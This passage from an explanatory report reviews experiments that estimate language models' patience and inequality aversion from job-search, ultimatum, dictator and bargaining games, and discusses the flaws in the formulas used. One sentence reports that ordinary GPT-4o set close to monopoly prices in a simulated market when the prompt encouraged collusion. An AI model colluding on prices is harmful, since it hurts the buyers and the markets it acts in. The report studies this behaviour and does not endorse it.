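The larger models usually had a clear threshold. Gemma 3, the largest of the eight, had one in nearly every experiment, and the two Mistral Small models and Phi 4 had one almost as often. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost any offer, while OLMo 2 accepted too few. The two reasoning variants of Phi 4 did worse than plain Phi 4, although Microsoft trained them to work through mathematics and logic problems.

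The first two columns of numbers below count the experiments that produced a reservation wage and those that also produced a δ. The other columns give the average δ in each version, estimated by a regression that holds the economic conditions at typical values and the benefit below the mean wage.

| Model | Reservation wages | δ exists | δ, asset version | δ, market version | δ, job version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
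| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | 0.96 | – | 0.44 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | – | – | – | – |

Cook and colleagues estimated an average δ that was generally between 0.2 and 0.8 across models and wordings. Estimates for a single model and wording typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so the same model could look moderately patient in one experiment and very impatient in the next.

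These averages leave out experiments without a δ. In many of those, the model switched from refusing to accepting offers at a wage below the benefit. A threshold that low suggests more impatience than any δ can represent, so leaving these cases out probably makes the models look more patient than they were.

Even so, the values are far below any plausible human discount factor. The job version uses daily wages, and a worker with a daily δ of 0.48 would value $100 received in a week at 59 cents today.

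### Attempts to change the estimates

Compared with the asset version, the job wording raised δ for four models, by as much as 0.46. It lowered δ by 0.38 for Phi 4 and 0.52 for OLMo 2, and left it unchanged for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. Cook and colleagues suggest that most of the models have impatient underlying preferences and that knowledge of McCall's theory makes them act more patiently, but they acknowledge other interpretations are possible.

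One is that the versions provide different information. The job and asset prompts describe offers as normally distributed. The market prompt gives only the mean and standard deviation of offers in previous rounds, so the model has to predict whether future offers will be similar. A seller who expects prices to fall should accept less, however patient they are. Beliefs about future offers also affect what people will accept. Rattenborg, Sebald and colleagues told a random half of 9,000 Danish job seekers what comparable workers earned after finding a job. Those who had been too optimistic lowered their reservation wages, and those who had been too pessimistic raised them.

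Personas had almost no effect on the job-search answers. They explained at most 6% of the variation for any model and about 1% for Gemma 3, which had responded strongly to the same personas in the dictator game.

Control vectors worked on only some models. Cook and colleagues built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, because the process might end, so waiting involves risk as well as delay. Neither vector was clearly better. The risk vector moved Phi 4's δ across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but left Gemma 3's unchanged at every strength they tried.

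The task counts every refusal as patience, so a vector that merely makes "no" more likely would raise δ. Phi 4's response therefore doesn't show that the vector acts on an attitude to risk or time. A default tendency to say "yes" would lower δ, and Mistral v0.3 may have had an extreme form of this tendency. Auditors could check for both effects by also asking whether the worker should keep searching, so that "yes" means refusing the offer.

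### Impatience or miscalculation

The parameter δ may not measure patience, because the objective stated in the prompt is to "maximize your lifetime income". Under that objective, a dollar counts the same whenever it arrives, as long as the worker is alive to receive it. In the masked versions, the objective is likewise to get the largest total before the game ends or the market collapses. Each question therefore has a correct answer that doesn't depend on a preference about time.

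The correct discount factor is one minus the daily chance of dying. In the example with a benefit of 100 and a mean wage of 200, the best threshold is 271 if that chance is 1%, 235 if it is 5% and 216 if it is 10%. A model with a much lower threshold has either miscalculated or disregarded the instruction.

A model can easily miscalculate w*. The equation has w* on both sides, so solving it takes trial and error, and the prompt allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Mistakes also reduce income less than the estimated δ suggests. With a 1% chance of dying, a worker who switches at 200 instead of 271 loses about 13% of expected lifetime income, but the estimated δ falls from 0.99 to 0.83. A worker who switches at 150 loses about 22%, and the estimate falls to 0.48.

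Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit. This is a mistake at any level of patience, because the job pays less than the benefit from the first day. But errors may not account for the whole gap between the models' thresholds and the correct ones.

Another test is how thresholds respond to changing conditions. The next table shows how three workers' reservation wages should change in the same example.

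| Change | Worker with δ = 0.48 | Worker with δ = 0.83 | Worker with δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | 150 | 200 | 271 |
| Ending chance rises from 0 to 10% | −5 | −15 | −58 |
| Standard deviation of wages rises from 50 to 60 | +1 | +6 | +17 |
| Benefit rises from 100 to 110 | +6 | +3 | +1 |
| Mean wage rises from 200 to 210 | +4 | +7 | +9 |

Cook and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ending chance changed the reservation wage by less than two dollars for seven of the eight models, and none of those changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. OLMo 2's reservation wage rose by almost six dollars, although a greater risk of losing everything is a reason to accept a lower wage. People's reservation wages do respond to how long they can afford to wait. Davis and Krolikowski (2024) found in *Reservation Wages Revisited* that the reservation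 wages of unemployed Americans fall faster when their benefits run out sooner.

A model that correctly maximised lifetime income would react strongly to the ending chance, so the flat response is good evidence that these models weren't maximising it correctly. It's much weaker evidence against impatience, because a truly impatient worker hardly cares about the distant future and so has little reason to react when that future becomes less likely.

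The responses to the benefit and the mean wage help distinguish between models. For the two Mistral Small models, an increase of one standard deviation in either raised the threshold by 24 to 33 dollars, while the spread of wages had almost no effect. That is roughly how a worker with a δ of 0.48 should behave, provided the experiments varied the benefit and the mean by similar amounts.

Someone who knew nothing about search theory and just picked the midpoint between the benefit and the average wage would behave the same way. With a mean wage of 200 and a standard deviation of 50, this rule implies a δ between 0.42 and 0.50 for any benefit from 0 to 150. An auditor would therefore mistake the rule of thumb for stable impatience.

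No level of patience fits the Phi 4 reasoning variants. Their thresholds rose by 47 or 48 dollars with the mean wage but by only about 4 dollars with the benefit. A worker whose threshold depends so little on the benefit must be very patient. A very patient worker should also respond strongly to the spread of wages and the ending chance, but these models responded to neither.

Accepting any offer above the average wage would produce this pattern. In the example, this rule implies a δ of 0.91 when the benefit is 0, 0.83 when it is 100 and 0.33 when it is 190. When the benefit exceeds the average wage, following the rule means accepting offers below the benefit, which no δ can explain. The published results are similar. Both reasoning variants had lower δ in experiments with higher benefits, and no δ could explain more than half of their reservation wages.

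The wording and economic conditions together explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the thresholds, so the models were following some regular policy. Translating that policy into a discount factor produces the scatter, which suggests that the McCall formula describes the policy poorly.

Risk aversion probably doesn't explain the low values. The McCall formula assumes that workers care only about average income, whereas all the models in the portfolio task were somewhat risk-averse. But a worker with δ = 0.99 and logarithmic utility would still wait for an offer of about 261, from which an auditor who ignored risk aversion would infer a δ of 0.98.

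Models also tend to look patient when the question requires less calculation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3, Gemini and Claude models a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The estimated discount rates imply that a month's delay reduces a reward's value by about 5% for Gemini and Claude, compared with 28% for people. The job-search experiment used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

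### Designs that could separate the two

An auditor could first run a competency test like the one Fish and colleagues use for choices between money now and money later, where the prompt states the annual interest rate to apply. In a job search, the prompt could say that the worker values each day's income at 95% of the previous day's. A model that still switched at 150 would be miscalculating or ignoring the instruction.

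In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. One of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess, or it can check a box first, which multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor stated in the prompt. The best policy is to guess once the probability of the most likely box exceeds the discount factor. If that probability is 60%, the model should guess when checking halves the reward and check when checking reduces it by a fifth.

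When Qwen knew the probabilities and could reason before answering, it followed the best policy in 94% of 100 problems. With reasoning switched off, it did so in only 20%, although the discount factor and the probabilities were the same. An estimate of patience based on the answers given without reasoning would have reflected how well the model calculates rather than how patient it is.

The score also fell to 23% when the model could reason but did not know the probabilities. This drop is weaker evidence of the model's skill, since nobody can apply the rule without knowing the probabilities. It matters for the market version of the job search, where the model has to guess what future offers will look like.

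Reasoning does not always help, as the Phi 4 variants show, and neither does stating the rule. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that look up information with a search tool and often keep searching after judging the results useless. Telling them the stopping rule or the cost of each search changed when they stopped, but made that decision depend only partly on the evidence they had found. An agent given a fixed budget tended to use it up and stop at the deadline.

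Measuring preference requires the opposite change to the prompt, which is to remove the instruction to maximise lifetime income and make the arithmetic easy. For example, the model could choose between 200 a day from today and 100 today followed by 250 a day from tomorrow. The first option is better only if δ is below two-thirds, so a model whose job-search answers implied a δ of 0.48 should choose it. If it chose the second option instead, its low reservation wage probably came from the difficulty of the search problem.

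Changing the length of a period would also help. Someone who dislikes delay should discount much more over a year than over a day, so if a model has the same threshold in both cases, that threshold probably doesn't reflect a time preference. Cook and colleagues did not run either comparison.

A third possible cause of a low threshold is that the model works out the right answer but fails to act on it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes this "knowing-doing gap" in experiments where models had to learn which of several actions earned the highest reward. Even the largest models tested tried only about two-thirds of ten possible actions before settling on one. An auditor could look for the gap by asking the model to state its reservation wage and comparing the answer with the offers it accepts.

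### Other experiments on when to stop searching

In most other experiments on stopping, the auditor sets the cost of continuing, so patience plays a smaller part. Models still stop too early in some cases and too late in others.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapted a game in which players choose one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden in a table, and players lose two points for each cell they reveal. People earned 161 points, compared with an average of 150 for choosing at random and about 184 for searching optimally.

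GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without looking and earned 147. GPT-4o mini paid to reveal far too much and earned 143, less than it would have made by guessing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 163 each, slightly more than people. The game involves no waiting and the instructions fix the objective, so the difference must come from how the models search. An auditor who interpreted these choices as patience would have wrongly concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo was extremely impatient and GPT-4o mini extremely patient.

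Ding and colleagues also found excessive search. They let Qwen3-8B answer factual questions from memory or look up a document first, which reduced the reward by between 35% and 90%. With reasoning off, the model looked up a document 98% of the time, almost regardless of the size of the penalty. With reasoning on, it did so 61% of the time and earned a higher reward.

Shopping agents more often stop too early. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents had to find the business that met all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, however many they could see, and tended to accept early proposals. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list but did not get better results. *PriceBench* (2026), a later benchmark for booking agents, estimates a model's preferences for price and quality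 only after the model has shown that it doesn't simply take the first proposal.

Much newer models also stop early under some conditions. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning, to buy the best product in an online shop with 88 pages of results. In a neutral version of the shop, the model succeeded in 90% of attempts. When the shop promoted other products and buried the best one, the model failed in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first page and buying an acceptable product.

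The request and the catalogue were the same in both versions, so a fixed preference for finishing quickly can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few good options is sensible if the first results are a fair sample of the rest. The model seems to have assumed they were, in a shop designed to make that assumption false. A job seeker who mistook a run of poor offers for the whole market would likewise accept too little. In a smaller shop with about 70 products, more reasoning did raise the model's success rate under the same kind of steering, from 52% to 90%.

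## Offering a split that can be refused: the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to split a pot with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Responders who care only about money should accept any positive amount, and proposers who expect this should offer almost nothing. But *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reviews evidence that proposers offer about 40% on average and that responders often refuse offers below 20%.

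### What each role reveals

A responder already knows the offer, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what they expect. Under the inequality formula from the dictator game, accepting a share *s* below half is worth s − η(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth nothing. At the lowest acceptable share the two are equal, which gives the envy aversion directly:

η = s/(1 − 2s)

Someone who refuses everything below 25% has an η of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A threshold of 10% implies an η of 0.125, one of 40% implies 2, and one of 45% implies 4.5. Near half, small changes in the threshold produce large changes in η, and no finite η explains a responder who insists on half.

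A proposer's choice also depends on how likely they think the responder is to accept. If q(p) is that probability for an offer of *p*, an offer of up to half is worth

q(p) × [(1 − p) − γ(1 − 2p)]

Suppose a proposer with no greed aversion (γ = 0) believes that the chance of acceptance rises linearly from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half. Offering 40% then earns 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the pot on average, and offering half earns 50%, so the proposer splits the money evenly. A proposer with γ above 0.5 would do the same whatever they believed. To estimate γ, the auditor has to ask the model what it expects, tell it how the responder will behave, or measure γ in a game without refusals.

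### Greed aversion from average offers

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) made an early attempt to estimate both parameters. They started with nine models released between mid-2023 and January 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and three sizes of Llama 2. Before fitting the parameters, they tested each model's competence by having it work out how much money each player would receive from a given offer or response. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B failed in both roles, and Llama 2 70B failed as proposer. The test covers only arithmetic, so a model could pass it and still misjudge which offers people refuse.

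The other six models played both roles 100 times for each pot size from $2 to $10. Average offers ranged from 46% of the pot for GPT-4 to 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. As responders, most of the models accepted lower offers than people do, so their estimated envy aversion was lower. Llama 2 13B refused every offer.

The estimates of greed aversion are much less reliable. Ross and colleagues calculated γ as 1 minus the average share offered, so a model that gave away nothing would get the highest score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most generous of the six, gets 0.38, and GPT-4 gets 0.54. The paper's comparison of the models' greed aversion with people's therefore has little value.

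The formula comes from a different game, where it is correct. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked people to choose between $20 for themselves with nothing for the other player, and an equal amount *x* for both. Someone indifferent between the two has 20 − 20γ = x, so γ = 1 − x/20. A low *x* means the person would give up a lot of money for equality. The other player cannot refuse, so caution doesn't affect the choice. Ross and colleagues replaced *x* with the average ultimatum offer, even though a high offer suggests generosity and a high *x* suggests selfishness.

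In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) also inferred γ from the average offer, this time for Google's Gemma 7B, a model from early 2024. They interpreted the result, 0.542, as a strong aversion to having more than the other player. They don't print the formula for γ, but 1 minus the average offer would give 0.542 for an offer of about 46%, in line with the 46% to 48% that Gemma offered when the players had names and genders. If they used that formula, their estimate has the same flaw. Even a corrected formula would not separate guilt from caution, because both raise the average offer.

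Their estimate of envy aversion, η = 0.454, is also too high. They report that Gemma accepted any positive offer, and a responder who takes $1 out of $10 can't have an η above 0.125. But offers had to be in whole dollars, so the smallest positive offer from a $3 pot was a third of it. For that pot, the formula gives an η of 1 even if the model accepted every positive offer. The $10 pot is more informative because it allows smaller shares.

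### The same models with and without refusals

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both the dictator game and the proposer's role in the ultimatum game, at five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 300 times per game and stake. The table averages the results over the stakes. It uses the model names from the paper's list of identifiers, which has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where the paper's text has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

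| Model | Average dictator offer | Average ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

If nothing else changed between the games, the threat of refusal could only raise a proposer's offer, and it did for the first five models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave almost nothing when the other player could not refuse, which suggests that most of the 19% it offered in the ultimatum game was due to caution. GPT-5 gave 34% even without the threat.

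The other five models offered less when the responder could refuse, which Polachek and colleagues see as a failure to distinguish the two games. But the ultimatum prompt also contains more advice. Both prompts tell the model that the smallest offer leaves it with the most money, and the ultimatum prompt adds a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any offer. Experimenters originally wrote these instructions to elicit low offers from people. GPT-4 could have lowered its offer from 49% to 22% because of that argument, rather than because it misunderstood the rules. A cleaner comparison would leave the advice out of both prompts.

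DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows how a model can form its beliefs. In one run with 20 rupees, it considered offering a single rupee, recalled that people often refuse less than 20%, and settled on five. Recalling the literature was a problem in the dictator game, but playing the ultimatum game well depends partly on knowing how people respond.

The dictator offers also changed with the stakes in ways no single γ can explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees in every run, but only 20% of 2,000.

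### Offers above half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models released between late 2023 and August 2025 as both proposer and responder, with pots from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. As responder, the model stated the lowest share it would accept. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for η to the average of those shares.

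| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

These values of η are only a rough guide because they depend on averages over very different situations. Llama 3.2 3B's η of 1.3 describes neither its insistence on at least half in most versions, which no finite η can explain, nor its acceptance of much less when it played for itself against another AI.

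The model's role also had a large effect on its offers. According to a regression that adjusts for the stakes, Llama 3.3 70B offered an AI opponent about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. Cook and colleagues told the adviser in their dictator experiment to get the most points. Araujo and Uhlig asked the adviser only how much to propose and why, so their result is better evidence that the role itself changes the offer.

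As in the dictator game, greed aversion can't explain why some models offered more than half. Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training with human feedback had made the models too polite. But the models' written reasons were mostly about the risk of refusal, and Araujo and Uhlig conclude in the abstract of their revised paper that "these altruistic offers actually reflect acceptance risk".

Fear of refusal doesn't easily explain the largest offers, though. A proposer who gives away 90% keeps a fifth of what an even split would leave them. To prefer this for the money alone, the proposer would have to believe that responders accept an even split less than a fifth as often as they accept 90%. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9, yet as a responder it asked for slightly less than half on average. Either it miscalculated or it was trying to get the offer accepted almost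 regardless of how little the person kept. An objective that rewards agreement for its own sake would fit such offers better than one that combines money with a dislike of inequality. The written reasons support this interpretation, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its offer.

They also tried to check whether the models maximised their expected payoff. This required knowing the proposer's beliefs, so they assumed that each proposer expected people to refuse any offer below 25% and an AI to refuse any offer below the tested model's own average threshold in the same situation. They then calculated how much of the highest possible payoff each proposer lost.

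By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B lost 96% when it played for itself against an AI, because it gave nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini lost more than 90% when advising a person, because it offered other people only about 4%, which the calculation treated as refused. Against an AI, both its offers and its own threshold were around 1% of the pot, so tiny differences decided whether an offer counted as a success or a total loss. A large loss can therefore mean that the proposer offered either too much or too little.

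The calculation does show one inconsistency. The distilled DeepSeek model recommended that people offer an AI about 10%, but as the AI receiving the offer, it would accept no less than 13% to 27%, depending on the stake, so it would have rejected the offer it recommended.

### Asking the model what it expects

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs instead of assuming them. Lu and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in an ultimatum game, a trust game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o played each set 50 times. It stated what it would do in both roles and how often it expected other players to make each choice. Lu and colleagues compared its answers with those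 of 112 people from an earlier experiment.

In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between an even split of 100 points and a fixed uneven one, such as 60 to 40. If the responder refuses the uneven split, each player gets 10 points. GPT-4o offered the even split 96% of the time, compared with 51% for people.

A selfish player with the stated beliefs would have little reason to make uneven offers. GPT-4o expected 72% of responders to accept the 60–40 split. A player offering that split would therefore earn 0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 points on average, less than the 50 from an even split. The same calculation favours an even split in three of the six versions, and in the other three the uneven offer would earn at most 3 points more.

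People were more optimistic about acceptance. At their average beliefs, the uneven offer would have earned them between 5 and 15 points more, and about half of them still chose the even split. Their even offers are thus better evidence of greed aversion than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o made almost twice as many. (The people who offered an even split may have been less optimistic than average, which would weaken the contrast.)

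The trust game provides stronger evidence about GPT-4o because the player who decides whether to return money moves last, so the other player can't refuse. In two versions, returning the money transferred 30 or 40 points from GPT-4o to the other player. GPT-4o returned it 86% and 88% of the time, compared with 27% and 18% for people. If only payoffs and inequality matter, returning the money requires a γ of at least 0.5.

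Lu and colleagues fitted one utility function to all three games. In this report's symbols, it is

u = (1 − κ) × E[own payoff, given beliefs] + κ × E[own payoff, if the other player acts the same way] − η × E[amount behind] − γ × E[amount ahead]

E is the average outcome. The parameter κ measures what the paper calls Kantian morality, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. GPT-4o's estimated γ was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people, and its κ was close to zero.

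This estimate separates guilt from caution only if GPT-4o acts on the beliefs it states. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because it accepted 92% of uneven offers but predicted that only 63% of others would, and its choices hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Lu and colleagues treat the parameters as a summary of the model's behaviour, not as its real preferences.

They also gave the games to OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, both released in 2025. These models almost never cooperated, except by accepting uneven offers, as a player who cares only about money would, and they expected little cooperation from others. GPT-4o had to answer in at most 20 characters, with no room to work through the payoffs, so part of the difference between it and the reasoning models may be skill rather than preference.

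### Training a model towards a chosen objective

Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o on objectives that they had chosen in advance. The self-interested version had this utility function:

u = E[own payoff, given beliefs]

The Kantian version gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

u = ½ × E[own payoff, given beliefs] + ½ × E[own payoff, if the other player acts the same way]

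Each version learned from 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example set the player's beliefs about cooperation to the rates observed among people, then worked out the best strategy step by step. In one example for the self-interested version, cooperating first earns 81 points if the other player cooperates too and 34 if not, which averages 47.16 with a 28% chance of cooperation. Defecting first earns 43.72 on average, so the player should cooperate when moving first. When moving second, it should always defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player has done.

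GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates whether the prompt described the agent as self-interested or moral, so prompting alone had not worked. The next table shows what training changed.

| | People | GPT-4o | Trained, self-interested | Trained, Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
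| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| γ | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| η | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The clearest success is in the game used for training. The self-interested version stopped cooperating after the other player had cooperated, as its objective requires. But it still cooperated every time it moved first, even when defection would have been much more profitable according to its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training included too many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice.

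The new objectives carried over poorly to the ultimatum game. Even splits were the best offers for both trained versions, given how many refusals they expected. Their own refusals are harder to justify, because accepting an uneven split always earns more points than the 10 from refusing. Under either objective, they should always accept. Ordinary GPT-4o accepted 92% of these offers, but the version trained to care only about its own payoff accepted 56%, and none when the split was 85 to 15.

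These refusals look like envy, yet the joint estimate of η across both games is about zero. The responder's choices alone imply a higher value. The self-interested version accepted 30 points out of 100 in 96% of cases and 25 points in only 24%. Because refusing is worth 10 points, accepting 30 implies an η below 0.5, and refusing 25 implies an η above 0.3. The joint estimate is lower because a single η doesn't describe both games, and it also has to fit the model's choice to cooperate first and risk ending up far behind.

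The γ estimates of 0.22 and 0.44 also missed their target, which was zero under both objectives. The Kantian version's κ estimate of 0.41 was reasonably close to its target of 0.5. Training on one game can evidently move a model's play in an intended direction without giving it the intended utility function.

Lu and colleagues also found some differences outside these games, in a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less and the Kantian version charged the least. When the prompt emphasised competition, the Kantian version set prices lower than ordinary competition would produce.

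### What people expect of a model that plays for them

An auditor who finds a high γ must still decide whether it is a fault. The usual benchmark is the estimate of γ for people, but people may not want a model to behave as they do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, examined this with 2,658 participants from representative samples in Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various choices were and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which rewarded them for reporting what they thought others considered appropriate rather than their own opinion.

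In the dictator experiment, each of 1,153 British participants rated all eleven ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had made the choice, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants rated offers from a model as less appropriate, although the most common response stayed the same. In the ultimatum game, they considered it more appropriate for a person to refuse a machine's offer than a human's. They did not object more to a machine refusing an offer than to a person doing so.

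These norms are a reason not to use average human giving as the target for a model that divides money on someone's behalf. An offer that people would tolerate from a person may seem less acceptable from that person's software. If people act on these norms and refuse offers from machines more often, a model that aims only to earn money for its user has to offer more than the user would, so its higher offer would not be evidence of a higher γ.

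The norm ratings don't measure what the user wants, however. Someone who delegates a negotiation may prefer a larger share to general approval. In an experiment by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (*Ultimatum bargaining*, 2024), people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up money when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings. Some of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts mention only "another artificial intelligence model", leaving out who would receive the money.

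## Haggling over several rounds: what negotiated prices reveal

An ultimatum game ends after one offer, whether the other side accepts or rejects it. In most real negotiations, the other side can make a counteroffer, and the two sides reach a price over several rounds. An auditor can then observe opening offers, concessions and delays as well as the final price. But the final price depends on both bargainers, so an auditor can infer less from it about either one.

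### Two benchmarks for a negotiated price

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $100 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $200. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $100 gap between their limits is the surplus, and the price determines how they divide it.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain. They should agree on the price *p* that maximises the product of their gains:

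(p − 100) × (200 − p)

The product is highest at $150, which splits the surplus equally because both utilities are linear in price, so each extra dollar is always worth the same. If the seller's utility instead grew with the square root of the gain, as it might for a risk-averse seller, the product would be highest at about $133. Two selfish bargainers in equal positions should split the surplus evenly, so an even split is weak evidence of a preference for equality.

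Ariel Rubinstein's model from 1982 describes the haggling itself. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay multiplies its value to them by their discount factors, δ₁ and δ₂. A player accepts any offer that is at least as good as waiting a round and making the next proposal. Let *x* be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and *y* the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept:

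1 − x = δ₂y

1 − y = δ₁x

Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If player 2's falls to 0.4, player 1 gets 94%. If player 1's is 0.4 and player 2's is 0.9, player 1 gets only 16%. As both players become perfectly patient, the advantage of proposing first disappears and the division approaches Nash's even split. In theory, player 2 should accept the first offer, so there is no delay.

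### Inferring patience from a price

When both players have the same discount factor, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), so an auditor can work backwards from the share:

δ = 1/x − 1

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) made this calculation for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*. One copy of the model played the seller, who always made the first offer, and another played the buyer. Both knew the seller's cost, $1,000, and the item's value to the buyer. When the prompts described busy agents who wanted to close the deal quickly, the seller got about 78% of the surplus, which implies a δ of 0.28. When the prompts asked for patience, the seller got about 63%, which implies 0.59.

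These numbers rest on the strong assumptions that the players are equally patient, care only about money and reason correctly. In the standard version of the game, as *GLEE* (2024) describes it, they also know each other's discount factors and can bargain forever. If the players may differ in patience, one price can't determine both discount factors. For example, a share of 63% also fits a seller with a δ of 0.9 facing a buyer with a δ of 0.855.

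The seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000, which Deng and colleagues took as evidence of an internal discount factor. But a seller who always aimed for three-quarters of the surplus would produce the same pattern without discounting. The "busy" prompt also told the seller to settle for a slightly lower price if necessary, and gave the buyer a similar instruction. The low estimate may therefore show that the model followed an instruction to concede.

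In another test, the busy seller no longer knew what the item was worth to the buyer, and the average price fell to the midpoint. Anyone who applied the formula to that price would conclude that the same busy agents were perfectly patient. But the formula doesn't hold when one side has private information, as is the case in most real negotiations.

### Assigning patience instead of inferring it

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave both agents their discount factors in the prompt, so we can check whether the formula would recover them. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, was among the oldest. The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, were all from late 2025.

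In each negotiation, a seller and a buyer bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The agents had ten rounds to reach a deal and earned nothing if they failed. The study included 9,840 negotiations, 2,160 of them in the main experiment, where each model played against itself.

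The agents in the main experiment reached a deal 98.9% of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. After discounting, they captured only 66.2% of the possible surplus.

The models also divided the surplus more evenly than their assigned patience implied. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the discount factors were reversed, buyers got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium.

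Suppose an auditor knew that one side's discount factor was 0.9 and used Rubinstein's formula to infer the other side's. Averaging over who proposes first and ignoring the private information, the auditor would infer about 0.85 for the impatient buyer and 0.77 for the impatient seller, although the prompt had assigned 0.4 to each. Prices can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of patience even when the prompt gives the model the right value.

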